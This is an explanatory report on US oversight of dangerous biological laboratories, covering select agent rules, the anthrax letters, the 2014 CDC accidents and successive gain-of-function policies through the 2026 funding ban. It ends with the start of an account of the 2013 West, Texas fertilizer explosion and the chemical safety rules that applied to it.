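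The agency is collecting lessons from nuclear sites on how well its safety standards and security guidance work during an armed conflict. New guidance could recommend larger diesel stocks, spare transformers and trained replacements for key staff, though it could not equip an operator to repel an army. The extra supplies and staff would also help a plant after an earthquake or a severe storm.

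## Dividing responsibility in biological laboratories

Every nuclear power plant needs a licence, but a laboratory in the United States that grows dangerous microbes may not. Whether anybody inspects the laboratory depends on which microbes it keeps, what its staff do with them and who funds the work. Biosafety rules came first and mostly bind laboratories that receive federal money, while the later biosecurity rules cover laboratories that keep microbes or toxins on a specific list.

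### Biosafety from Camp Detrick to the four levels

Biosafety began in a weapons programme. During the Second World War the US Army started developing biological weapons at Camp Detrick in Maryland, where staff had to grow anthrax and other microbes without infecting themselves or the nearby town. In April 1955 Detrick staff met colleagues from the Army's other biological warfare laboratories to compare methods of containment and decontamination, according to *Charting a New Course for Biosafety in a Changing World* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022). The meeting became annual, later opened to civilians, and led to a professional association in 1984.

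The National Research Council cites counts of more than 4,000 laboratory infections between 1930 and 1978, 168 of them fatal, and more than 1,200 over the next two decades, with 22 deaths. Both counts are probably too low, because laboratories do not report every infection.

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms and called the result recombinant DNA. Nobody knew how dangerous the resulting microbes might be, so scientists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to discuss precautions. The next year the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines. Since then, an institution that breaks them has risked losing its federal grants, but one that uses only private money has been free to ignore them.

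In the 1980s the NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, published a manual describing four biosafety levels.

| Level | Example of a microbe in the matching risk group | Main precautions |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | *Bacillus subtilis*, harmless to healthy adults | Coat, gloves and a sink |
| 2 | Rabies virus | Limited access, and a ventilated cabinet for work that may splash |
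| 3 | Tuberculosis bacteria | Controlled access through two sets of doors, with air flowing inwards |
| 4 | Ebola virus | A separate building or isolated zone, with sealed cabinets or full-body suits |

The match is only rough, since the right level also depends on what staff do with the microbe.

### A list of dangerous microbes

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist with links to white supremacist groups, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a commercial repository. Owning them was not in itself a federal crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud. Congress responded in 1996 with a law that restricted the acquisition and transfer of microbes suitable for weapons. But a laboratory that already had such microbes could keep them without registering, as long as it did not ship them.

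Congress closed that gap in 2002, after someone mailed anthrax to journalists and senators. Laboratories now had to register to possess or use any "select agent" (a listed microbe or toxin), and the FBI had to screen their staff. The list had 68 entries in 2024. Tran (2025), in *Trends in Demographics Among Biosafety Professionals*, lists these rules among those that have changed the biosafety officer's job.

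Anthrax shows why a safety ranking could not also serve as a security list. The NIH puts it in the second-lowest of its four risk groups because it doesn't normally spread between people and antibiotics usually work if patients get them early. But its spores survive for decades and an attacker can spread them as a powder, so the select agent rules put it in their highest tier.

A list of regulated microbes is easy to enforce because an inspector can check whether a freezer contains any of them. In an essay, the biosafety officer David Gillum (2025) criticises American rules since 2001 for relying on static lists of materials. A virus can become more dangerous during an experiment and remain unlisted.

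### One laboratory and its overseers

Suppose a university uses a federal grant to study genetically altered anthrax bacteria for a vaccine. Its institutional biosafety committee reviews the experiment first. The NIH guidelines require this committee to have at least five members, including two from outside the university. The members check whether the procedures, training and containment suit the microbe, but do not ordinarily consider whether a staff member might steal it.

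The university employs a biosafety officer, who trains staff, inspects laboratories and responds when something goes wrong. In *The Making of a Biosafety Officer* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2023), an officer with 28 years' experience recalls explosions, fires, spills, needlestick injuries and missing inventory. Because missing inventory can be a security problem, the biosafety officer may discover such a problem before any security specialist does.

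The university must also register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the CDC runs with an agency of the agriculture department. The program's inspectors check locks, access records and inventories, but also containment and the biosafety plan. The university must report any theft, loss or release.

The FBI checks the name and fingerprints of each person who will have access against criminal, immigration and other records. The law bars, among others, people with serious criminal convictions and users of illegal drugs. The FBI does not interview colleagues as part of this check. Under rules issued in 2012, laboratories with the most dangerous agents must assess their own staff's suitability, and keep doing so for as long as the staff have access.

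Changing the microbe or the source of money changes who is watching:

| Work on altered microbes | Committee review under NIH rules | Select agent inspections | FBI screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal grant, listed agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Federal grant, unlisted agent | Yes | No | No |
| Private money only, listed agent | No | Yes | Yes |
| Private money only, unlisted agent | No | No | No |

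The last two rows assume that the institution receives no NIH support for recombinant research, because a grant for one project makes its other recombinant work subject to the guidelines.

### Work that no federal programme checks

A company in the bottom row still has to obey workplace safety law, and a few cities, including Cambridge, Massachusetts, apply the NIH guidelines to private firms. But no federal biosafety or biosecurity programme would routinely inspect it. *Getting Serious About Improving Biosafety*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes American practice as "limited oversight of much research and substantial oversight of limited research".

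Nobody knows exactly how many laboratories are in this position. The National Research Council reported in 2011 that the number of level 3 laboratories registered for select agents rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,495 in 2010. Level 3 laboratories without select agents did not have to register, and no federal agency had to count them. In December 2022 a city inspector in Reedley, California, found a private laboratory in a supposedly vacant warehouse after noticing a garden hose coming out of the building. The laboratory held mice and containers labelled with the names of pathogens.

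Microbes exempt from the select agent rules can also kill. In 2009, a University of Chicago researcher died of plague after working with an exempt strain, which was weakened because it could not take up iron well. He had an undiagnosed condition that caused iron to build up in his body. The Michael E. DeBakey Institute's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) gives the case as an example of an accidental release.

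Even the most heavily regulated laboratories go unchecked at times. In *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure*, Gillum and Vogel (2026) point out that overseers concentrate on approvals and inspections, while staff, equipment and experiments change between these checks. They add that several bodies may review the same work while nobody is clearly responsible for other activities.

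The DeBakey Institute at Texas A&M University wants an independent body to oversee both public and private laboratories. *Establishing a national biosafety and biosecurity agency for the United States* (2024) proposes combining rules now spread over the CDC, the NIH and two other agencies. This would reduce duplication, but the paper acknowledges that without new legislation, a national agency could only invite privately funded laboratories to take part in oversight of research that could be misused. Congress would have to extend the law to cover these laboratories (the bottom row of the table).

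### The anthrax letters as an insider case

The anthrax letters of September and October 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI first pursued the wrong scientist, but after a long investigation it concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, formerly Camp Detrick. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, so the case never went to trial.

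If the FBI was right, this was the kind of insider attack that is hardest to prevent. Ivins had permission to be in the laboratory, knew how to purify spores and was in charge of the flask that investigators identified as the source of the mailed spores. He even helped the FBI examine material from the letters.

An inventory offers little protection against such a person. Stealing plutonium reduces the amount in storage, but a microbiologist can remove a drop of anthrax culture, grow more elsewhere and leave the number of vials unchanged. The FBI's screening would not necessarily have helped either, since it looks for a short list of disqualifying facts. Ivins kept working with dangerous pathogens for several years after the screening began. He had a history of psychiatric treatment, but on mental health grounds the law bars only people whom the authorities have committed to an institution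 or formally found mentally unfit. Colleagues and supervisors had a better chance of noticing a change in him, and the 2012 rules on suitability are based on that reasoning.

In December 2001 Ivins found what he took to be anthrax contamination in his office area, cleaned it with bleach and did not report it for months. This looked like a biosafety lapse, but it was also a possible clue in the anthrax letter attacks. He should have reported it whether or not he was at fault for the contamination or involved in the attacks.

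The scientific evidence was weaker than the FBI claimed. Its scientists had found four genetic variants in the letters' spores and looked for the same combination in more than 1,000 samples from laboratories. The few samples with all four came from Ivins's flask or from cultures grown from it. A National Research Council committee reviewed this work in 2011 and found the results consistent with the flask being the source, but said that science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The FBI had not thoroughly explored whether the same variants could have arisen independently in another culture. The committee took no position on Ivins's guilt. The case against him therefore rests heavily on circumstantial evidence, such as his late hours alone in the laboratory. More than 100 other people had access to spores from the flask.

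### The accidents of 2014

In June 2014, staff at a CDC laboratory in Atlanta treated anthrax bacteria with acid to kill them. They saw no growth on a test plate after a day, so they sent the material to colleagues in laboratories with fewer precautions. A week later somebody noticed bacteria growing on the plate. Dozens of employees might have inhaled live spores, though none fell ill.

The CDC then disclosed that one of its influenza laboratories had contaminated a mild bird flu sample with a deadly strain and shipped it to an agriculture department laboratory, where it killed chickens. The recipients had reported the contamination to the CDC laboratory in May, but the agency's leaders did not hear of it until July. The same month, employees clearing a government storeroom in Maryland found vials of smallpox from the 1950s, two of which contained live virus. An international agreement allows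 only two laboratories to keep smallpox, one in Atlanta and one in Siberia.

Nobody in these cases seems to have meant any harm, so screening staff for criminal records would not have prevented them. The cases were still security problems, because live anthrax reached rooms that were not registered for it, and vials of smallpox lay for decades where a thief could have found them. An inventory check would not have revealed the vials, because no inventory listed them.

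The anthrax accident also exposed a conflict between the CDC's roles, because it both regulates select agents and works with them. Inspectors from the agriculture department therefore investigated the CDC. Britain had faced a similar problem in 2007, when foot-and-mouth virus probably escaped through badly maintained pipes at the Pirbright research site. The agriculture ministry regulated the site and also paid for much of its work. The government later transferred inspections to the Health and Safety Executive.

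In 2017 the Federal Select Agent Program began requiring laboratories to validate their methods for killing listed microbes. Congress had created the rules to stop terrorists, but they now also covered scientists who accidentally failed to kill the microbes.

### Health advice and a weapons treaty

Biology has no counterpart to the IAEA, which handles nuclear safety and security in one department. The World Health Organization advises laboratories and health ministries. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents except for peaceful purposes such as vaccines. The convention has no inspectors to investigate suspicious outbreaks, such as the one at Sverdlovsk in the Soviet Union in 1979.

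Neither WHO's advice nor the Biological Weapons Convention gives an international body power over an ordinary laboratory. The advice is voluntary, and the convention leaves enforcement within each country to its government. Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, also covers biological weapons, but it binds states, not laboratories. Under the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement on disease control, governments report on biosafety and biosecurity together, but they mainly assess themselves.

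### Joining the two as biorisk management

"Biorisk management" means managing the risks of accidental and deliberate harm together. A voluntary European agreement set out a management system for it in 2008, and the International Organization for Standardization published a standard, ISO 35001, in 2019. A laboratory that adopts the standard identifies its risks, assigns responsibility for controlling them, checks the results and makes improvements.

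WHO's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024), which the US Defense Department helped to fund, calls biosecurity "inseparable from biosafety". It lists inventories, access control, training and transport among the measures they share, protective clothing as a biosafety measure, and staff vetting as a biosecurity measure. It recommends that an institution's biosafety committee review high-risk work first, followed by a national regulator.

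WHO also departs from nuclear usage by defining an accident to include negligence that results in theft or misuse. If a technician forgets to lock a freezer and a thief empties it, WHO's definition makes that an accident, although the theft is deliberate. This definition makes sense for a laboratory manager, who can make sure freezers are locked, but it would be a poor guide for the police.

Some people in biosafety oppose merging it with biosecurity. The 2022 essay in Issues in Science and Technology argues that combining the two could weaken both, because biosafety grew out of microbiology and worker protection, while biosecurity grew out of defence and law enforcement. It also notes that few practitioners know both fields well. These are good reasons to keep separate specialists and confidential channels for threats. They are weaker reasons to avoid joint planning, since both fields have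 to consider the same freezers, doors and delivery drivers.

### How biosafety staff see their work

American institutions have largely merged the jobs of biosafety and biosecurity. Gillum, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*, surveyed 1,096 people on professional and official contact lists and received 541 replies, 520 of them from the United States. Of the 445 who described their roles, 306 were responsible for both biosafety and biosecurity, 92 for biosafety alone and 14 for biosecurity alone. But among the 295 who estimated their time, 205 spent about three-quarters or more of it on biosafety and only 17 spent that much on biosecurity, so institutions seem mostly to have added security duties to safety posts.

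Many people in these posts work alone. Sixty-eight respondents said their institution had only one biosafety or biosecurity practitioner. One-person teams rated their institution's system for reporting rule-breaking at 3.32 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.99 for teams of five or more. Because respondents rated their own institutions, the scores reflect their confidence in the system more than how well it works.

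*Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports on a two-day workshop where 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers discussed a since-withdrawn federal policy on high-risk experiments. Most participants supported the policy's aims, but many expected it to increase paperwork more than safety. One predicted that scientists would learn to word their proposals to avoid review. Some wanted binding law with fines, because a policy tied to grants doesn't cover researchers without them.

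Gillum and Vogel's 2026 paper draws on a smaller meeting, with 12 named participants, and on earlier surveys, workshops and an unstated number of interviews. Biosafety staff at the meeting said that raising a concern could damage their relationships with colleagues or make them look obstructive, so some softened or delayed their warnings. They also found it hard to show managers the value of accidents that had not happened. The scientists they supervise may not see how much is left to do. *Unmet Expectations* (Greene, Relman and Palmer, 2025) surveyed 127 researchers at one American university, who felt responsible for managing biological risks and were broadly positive about their efforts. Most nevertheless fell short of the expectations placed on them.

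Gillum and Vogel worked on the survey, the workshop and the 2026 paper, and co-wrote the essay against merging the fields, so these sources do not independently confirm one another. The survey also reached few of the laboratories that federal rules do not cover. Of the 450 people who answered a question about funding, 368 worked at institutions that received federal money and only 67 said theirs did not.

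## Writing one rule for laboratory accidents and misuse

If an experiment makes a microbe more dangerous, the microbe might escape, and somebody might copy the work to do harm. In the United States, biosafety committees check the containment and the select agent rules control who can access listed microbes, but neither normally covers whether such an experiment is worth doing. Since 2004 the government has tried several times to write rules for that decision. It had separate policies for misuse and for pandemics, merged them in 2024, and in July 2026 replaced the merged policy with a ban on federal funding for the most dangerous work.

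### The Fink report

In 2001, Australian scientists who were trying to make a contraceptive vaccine for mice reported that they had accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated animals. Readers worried that someone might modify smallpox in the same way. A National Research Council committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink considered such cases in *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report.

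The committee named seven kinds of experiment that other scientists should discuss before anyone starts them. These experiments would make a vaccine ineffective, make a microbe resistant to drugs, make it more harmful, help it spread, let it infect new species, help it escape detection, or turn it into a weapon. The committee wanted existing biosafety committees to do the first review and proposed a national advisory board. The government soon set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in response.

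The committee was worried about misuse of the seven kinds of experiment, and officials later called such work dual-use research of concern (DURC), meaning legitimate life-science research whose results could be directly misapplied to cause serious harm. But most of them would also make an accident worse; for example, a virus that spreads more easily is more dangerous whether a terrorist releases it or a technician accidentally carries it home.

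### The bird flu experiments of 2011

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread from person to person. That year two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and pass on flu much as people do. The NIH had paid for the work. The scientists wanted to know whether H5N1 could cause a pandemic and which changes in wild viruses would be a warning.

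In December 2011 the advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. Other critics were more worried that the viruses would escape. They had a precedent in a flu strain that reappeared in 1977 after about 20 years. It was so similar to samples from the 1950s that it had probably come from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

Removing details from the papers would have made the experiments harder to copy, and stronger containment would have made an accident with the stored viruses less likely, but neither measure would have reduced the other risk. Only giving up the experiments would have removed both risks, but then nobody would have learned anything from them.

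Flu researchers voluntarily paused this kind of work in January 2012, and the pause ended up lasting a year. In March the board reversed its advice after reading revised versions of the papers. The vote was unanimous on Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 on Fouchier's. Both journals had published the papers in full by the end of June.

### One policy for misuse and another for pandemics

The government issued its first DURC policy in the same month as the board's reversal. Agencies had to review the research they funded for projects that used any of 15 listed microbes and toxins and might have any of seven effects, such as greater transmissibility. A second policy in 2014 made universities and other institutions responsible for finding these projects. If reviewers thought somebody could directly misapply the results, the scientists needed a plan to reduce the risk, and the plan might cover how they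 published.

The other policy was a response to accidents. In October 2014, after the CDC's mistakes with anthrax and bird flu that summer, the White House paused new funding for certain gain-of-function research, which gives a biological agent new or stronger properties. The pause covered experiments that scientists could expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air.

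The two sides in this dispute could not agree even roughly on the chance of an accident. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used records of laboratory infections to estimate that a year of such work in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier's estimate, which allowed for the precautions in his own laboratory, was millions of times lower. The records covered many kinds of laboratory but few cases, so neither estimate was as well supported as the failure rate of a common type of pump.

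The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a review process called P3CO, short for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight". A panel of officials examined projects that scientists could reasonably expect to create or use an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. It asked whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question.

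A project on H5N1 could need both reviews, while work on an unlisted microbe that nobody expected to cause a pandemic needed neither. In the P3CO panel's first five years, the health department sent it only a few projects. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, criticised the department for not explaining what "reasonably anticipated" meant. There was a similar complaint in 2026.

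### The policy of May 2024

The U.S. government combined the two policies on 6 May 2024 and gave institutions a year to prepare, according to its *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024). The combined policy sorted research into two categories.

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Misuse of the results | A pathogen that could cause a pandemic |
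| Microbes covered | A list, including all select agents | Any pathogen |
| What brings a project in | Any of nine effects, if somebody could misapply the results | An expected result that could spread widely among people and cause serious illness |
| Who decides | The institution and the agency that funds the work | The same, after a further review by the agency's parent department |

The new list was much longer than the old list of 15. It covered the select agents, the NIH's highest risk group and most of the next one, though it left out several familiar microbes, including the tuberculosis bacterium. The scientist in charge made the first assessment, and a committee at the institution checked it. A project that met both definitions went through the stricter Category 2 review.

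The combined rule gave scientists one document and one committee, which removed some duplication. It still used separate categories for the two older questions of what a malicious reader might do with the results and how far a pathogen might spread.

### An executive order and three late documents

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, "Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research", on 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. The order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the government had a new policy. Concern about such research had grown since the COVID-19 pandemic, whose origin is disputed. The Department of Agriculture told its grant holders that the order superseded the department's use of the 2024 policy, and the department refused applications for such research after 20 June 2025.

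The definition was broad. An NIH notice, quoted in the University of Maine's *Research Compliance*, applied it to research on any infectious agent or toxin that could cause disease "by enhancing its pathogenicity or increasing its transmissibility". The Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects stopped as a result, about half of them on tuberculosis.

The order set a deadline of early September 2025, 120 days away, for the new policy, but the White House didn't issue it until July 2026, more than ten months late. The White House also had 90 days to revise its rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA, but new ones seem to have appeared only in the autumn of 2026. Homeland Security Newswire listed a report on them from *Science* that November. A strategy for research without federal money was due after 180 days, but the July 2026 policy still describes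 this as something for a working group to explore.

### Seven outcomes and a funding ban

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) has the date 20 July, though officials released it on 28 July. It bars federal money for research that aims at, achieves or has "a substantial risk" of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the research could also have serious consequences for society. The outcomes are:

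1. making a biological agent more harmful
2. disrupting immunity to it or weakening a vaccine against it
3. making it resist useful treatments or evade detection
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse
5. changing which species or tissues it infects
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. creating or recreating an agent that is eradicated or extinct

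The first outcome includes creating mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Some scientists fear that immune systems would not recognise them.

Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, traces most of the list to the Fink report of 2004, and the list is almost the same as the seven effects in the 2012 DURC policy. But the government now treats these experiments much more strictly. In 2004 they were a subject for discussion, and in 2012 they needed a review if they involved one of 15 agents. Now the government will not fund them, whatever the agent.

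The policy applies the same test to accidents and misuse, regardless of cause, so a reviewer does not have to predict whether a virus would escape through an infected technician or be stolen. Its definition of serious consequences includes an uncontrolled outbreak that overwhelms hospitals, large losses to farming, and harm from dangerous information.

A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, can be funded after a review. It covers work that experts would judge to have a "non-trivial likelihood" of producing one of the seven outcomes. The policy excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

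The policy exempts work done entirely on a computer, even if it produces a design for a new agent, unless the work involves a foreign partner whom the policy excludes. Here the policy covers accidents better than misuse, because a design cannot infect the person who made it but someone could misuse it. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House science office will convene a group to follow developments in biology and artificial intelligence instead of prohibiting funding for research that uses AI.

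### The review body and the institutions

Before applying for federal money, the lead scientist must state in writing whether the project falls into either category. If it might, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the institution write a first analysis of the risks and benefits. If the agency is interested, they then write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks.

The plan must change the experiment so that it cannot become the prohibited kind. The policy also suggests safeguards, mainly against theft and misuse, such as better cybersecurity, restricted access to laboratories and materials, and warning a journal before submitting a paper. Containment is covered mainly by other rules.

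A single government-wide review body then has 90 days, where practicable, to make a recommendation. Its members must include specialists in biosafety, biosecurity, medicine, ethics and law enforcement. In a declared emergency, or for work critical to national security, officials can ask for the review to be completed within 30 days. The policy calls the body "independent third-party", but the funding agencies set it up, its members include officials, and the funding agency makes the final decision. The body is therefore more independent than a review inside the office that wants to fund the project, but less independent than an outside regulator.

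The review body may audit up to a quarter of scientists' statements that their work falls outside the policy. It must publish a yearly report on its recommendations, without sensitive details.

If a project unexpectedly seems to fall under the ban, the scientist must stop at once and tell the institution and the agency within 24 hours. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for life-science grants for up to five years. One scientist's violation may count against the whole institution. The law firm Butler Snow writes on Mondaq that false statements could also lead to claims under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its loss from people who knowingly obtain its money by deception.

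These penalties can also apply to someone who fails to *recognise* a dangerous result. That may make scientists more attentive, but it also discourages them from reporting their own mistakes. The policy would work better if the guidance promised leniency for late but honest reports.

### Research abroad and private money

The policy bars federal funding for any life-science research in a "country of concern", or by an institution or individual of concern elsewhere outside the United States. Even harmless work, such as a study of crop yields, would lose its grant in a listed country. The government had 120 days to draw up the lists. In other countries, agencies may fund work that could threaten public health or security only after checking that the institution's oversight meets American standards.

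In the United States, the ban still does not cover most privately funded research. Institutions that receive federal life-science funding must look for privately funded work of the same kind and report it each year. Institutions that receive none are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, though ignoring this may count against a later application. According to the policy, ending all such research would require a new law. A bill before Congress would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board.

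Existing rules for ordinary laboratory safety also stay separate. On 19 August 2026, NIH (2026) published a draft policy that would replace its guidelines on recombinant DNA with rules covering all biohazards, with less paperwork for low-risk research. The select agent rules also continue, so a laboratory with dangerous microbes may still have to follow three sets of rules, although the 2026 policy covers both accidents and misuse.

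### One project under both sets of rules

Suppose a university team wants federal money to study whether a farm animal virus could adapt to people. The virus isn't on any government list and usually causes mild illness. The team expects to produce a form that infects human cells more easily.

Under the 2024 policy, Category 1 would not apply because the virus is unlisted. Category 2 would apply only if the team could reasonably expect the result to spread widely among people and make them seriously ill. With a mild virus, the team would probably decide that Category 2 does not apply, and the university would agree. The work could begin once the biosafety committee had checked the containment. If Category 2 did apply, the department would review the project and could still approve it with safeguards.

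Under the 2026 policy, it doesn't matter that the virus is unlisted. A change in the species it infects is the fifth outcome, so the team has to ask how likely such a change is and whether the consequences could be serious. A mild illness might qualify if enough people caught it at once to overwhelm hospitals.

| Experts' view of the chance of a dangerous result | Treatment under the 2026 policy |
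|---|---|
| Technically possible but highly unlikely | The team states that the policy does not apply, and the review body may audit this |
| Non-trivial | The review body examines the project, and the team may have to change it |
| Substantial, or the aim of the work | No federal funding |

The policy gives no figures. If experts put the chance at one in a million, the project would clearly belong in the first row, and at one in two it would belong in the last. At one in 20, one reviewer might call the chance non-trivial and another substantial, and the project's funding would depend on the word chosen. The team might avoid the problem by studying parts of the virus that cannot reproduce, if those could answer the question.

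If a private foundation paid, the university could go ahead but would have to report the work. A company with no federal money would not have to report it. If the team planned to do the experiments in a listed country, the government would refuse the grant without considering the virus.

### Arguments over the new policy

In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, presents the policy as the first explicit prohibition of research that could endanger American lives. Earlier policies left it to reviewers to refuse or approve such projects. Wain-Hobson, who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, says the ban would have covered Fouchier's and Kawaoka's experiments. He also welcomes individual review of doubtful cases, because no list can anticipate everything researchers might do.

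The virus in the example supports his point about lists. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) likewise describes the main change as a move from listed pathogens to the possible consequences of the work.

Critics object that researchers have to guess at consequences instead of checking a list. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules fear the wording will add confusion. Lipsitch, who has argued for such rules since the bird flu dispute, is among them. According to Huxiu, he thinks the policy could be too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, sees it as an attempt to frighten scientists away from infectious disease research in general.

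Lipsitch has good grounds for saying that the text could be applied loosely or strictly. It defines a non-trivial likelihood but not a substantial risk, although the ban depends on the difference between the two. A footnote also instructs reviewers to weigh the possible benefits for vaccines and drugs against the harm. A generous reviewer could use that footnote to fund almost anything with a medical purpose, while a cautious one could treat the ban as absolute.

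The other main objection is that the ban will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The American Society for Microbiology argues that stopping several broad categories of research would make it harder to respond to infectious diseases, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Allen Segal, the society's strategy chief, would rather spend money on safer facilities and training. Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) have similar fears.

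Safer facilities are a good way to reduce the risk of escape, but they would not stop someone elsewhere from repeating a published experiment. The policy says it does not prohibit developing medical products against biological threats. This wording protects a company testing a vaccine more clearly than a team doing the earlier research that might show which vaccine to make.

The tuberculosis projects are the critics' best evidence. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so a laboratory outbreak would be unlikely to cause a sudden catastrophe. Some of the paused work also concerned antibodies rather than changes to the pathogen. But officials stopped these projects under the 2025 order, before the review body existed. If the body soon allows most of them to resume, the pauses will be evidence of a badly managed transition more than of a bad policy.

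In a separate decision in October 2026, NIH revived a network for studying emerging diseases but banned it from hunting for new viruses in wildlife. Researchers say the ban conflicts with the network's purpose, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026). The ban may prevent infections among people who collect samples, but it may also reduce warning of viruses that could spread to people naturally.

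### Waiting for guidance

Agencies had to turn these terms into guidance for universities, but the policy gives two different deadlines. One passage allows 180 days, which would end in mid-January 2027, and another allows 120, which would end on 17 November 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the earlier date and allows 90 days for setting up the review body, which would end on 18 October 2026. The policy itself is also inconsistent about which institutions need a review committee. One passage requires a committee only at institutions that propose or support potentially dangerous work, while another requires one at every institution that receives federal life-science money.

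It is not clear that any agency met the November deadline. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* listed announcements about the policy but no detailed guidance. On 17 November, the law firm Jones Day (2026) described the policy in a newsletter without mentioning any guidance. The newsletter is weak evidence, because it was short and could easily have omitted a document that came out the same day.

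The NIH has said the paused projects cannot resume until both the guidance and the review body exist. Each project flagged as potentially dangerous would then have to go through the new review.

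## Closing gaps between chemical safety and anti-terrorism rules

American chemical plants answer to different agencies for accidents and attacks. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) protects their workers, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) protects the people and land around them. From 2007 to 2023, the Department of Homeland Security also enforced anti-terrorism rules. Each agency has its own list of chemicals. A fertilizer store in the town of West, Texas, was subject to all three agencies' rules, but none was checking the ammonium nitrate that exploded there in 2013.

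### The explosion of 17 April 2013

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, reconstructed the event in *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016). At about 7:29 p.m., people reported smoke at the West Fertilizer Company. A police officer saw flames in the north-east corner of the wooden fertilizer building, and volunteer firefighters arrived soon afterwards. They ran a hose from a hydrant near the high school, but it ended about 200 metres short. The fire chief and his assistant were considering a full evacuation, although neither believed that the fertilizer would explode. Other people had parked at the high school to watch. The building exploded at about 7:51 p.m.

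The explosion killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public, injured more than 260 people and damaged more than 150 buildings outside the site. An apartment block, a nursing home and a school stood within 200 metres. The school was empty because it was evening.

The building held between 40 and 60 US tons of fertilizer-grade ammonium nitrate, and about 30 tons of it detonated. A railcar with another 100 tons overturned without exploding. Two tanks containing 17 tons of ammonia, a toxic gas stored as a pressurized liquid, also survived, though a valve leaked.

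Ammonium nitrate does not normally burn by itself, but it supplies oxygen to a fire and can detonate if heated and contaminated. The Chemical Safety Board concluded that the wooden bins had probably contaminated the ammonium nitrate and helped the fire spread. The building also had no automatic sprinklers.

### Two OSHA standards

OSHA's standard on explosives and blasting agents already applied to anyone who stored more than 1,000 pounds of ammonium nitrate, including fertilizer, and West had up to 120,000 pounds. But the standard's title suggests that it covers only the explosives industry. In 1997 the fertilizer industry's main trade association wrongly told EPA that the standard did not apply to a site unless it also handled explosives. OSHA had last inspected the West plant in 1985. The Chemical Safety Board found only nine earlier citations related to farm supplies under the part of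 the standard on ammonium nitrate, the latest from 1997.

Following the standard might not have prevented the explosion. The standard allowed bins made of treated wood and required sprinklers only for bagged stocks of more than 2,500 tons. After the explosion, OSHA issued the company 24 citations, nine of them for serious violations of this standard. The company paid penalties without admitting guilt.

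OSHA's process safety management standard is more demanding. It requires companies to analyse how a dangerous process might fail and what could happen if it did. OSHA chose to cover reactive chemicals with the two highest danger ratings, but left out ammonium nitrate even though it had the second-highest rating. It considered adding the chemical in the late 1990s, then dropped the idea because of limited resources and other priorities.

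The process safety standard covered ammonia in quantities of 10,000 pounds or more, and West had 34,000 pounds. But the standard exempted retailers, and OSHA counted any business as a retailer if more than half of its income came from sales to end users. West sold mainly to farmers, so it was exempt. Without the exemption, it would have had to consider what stood near its ammonia tanks, and might have recognised the danger from the ammonium nitrate next to them.

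### The risk plan and the county plan

EPA's Risk Management Program requires companies to plan for accidental releases of listed toxic and flammable substances. West filed a plan for its ammonia. The 2011 version identified toxic releases, equipment failure and earthquakes as major hazards, but not fire or explosion. The company did not have to consider ammonium nitrate because it was not on EPA's list.

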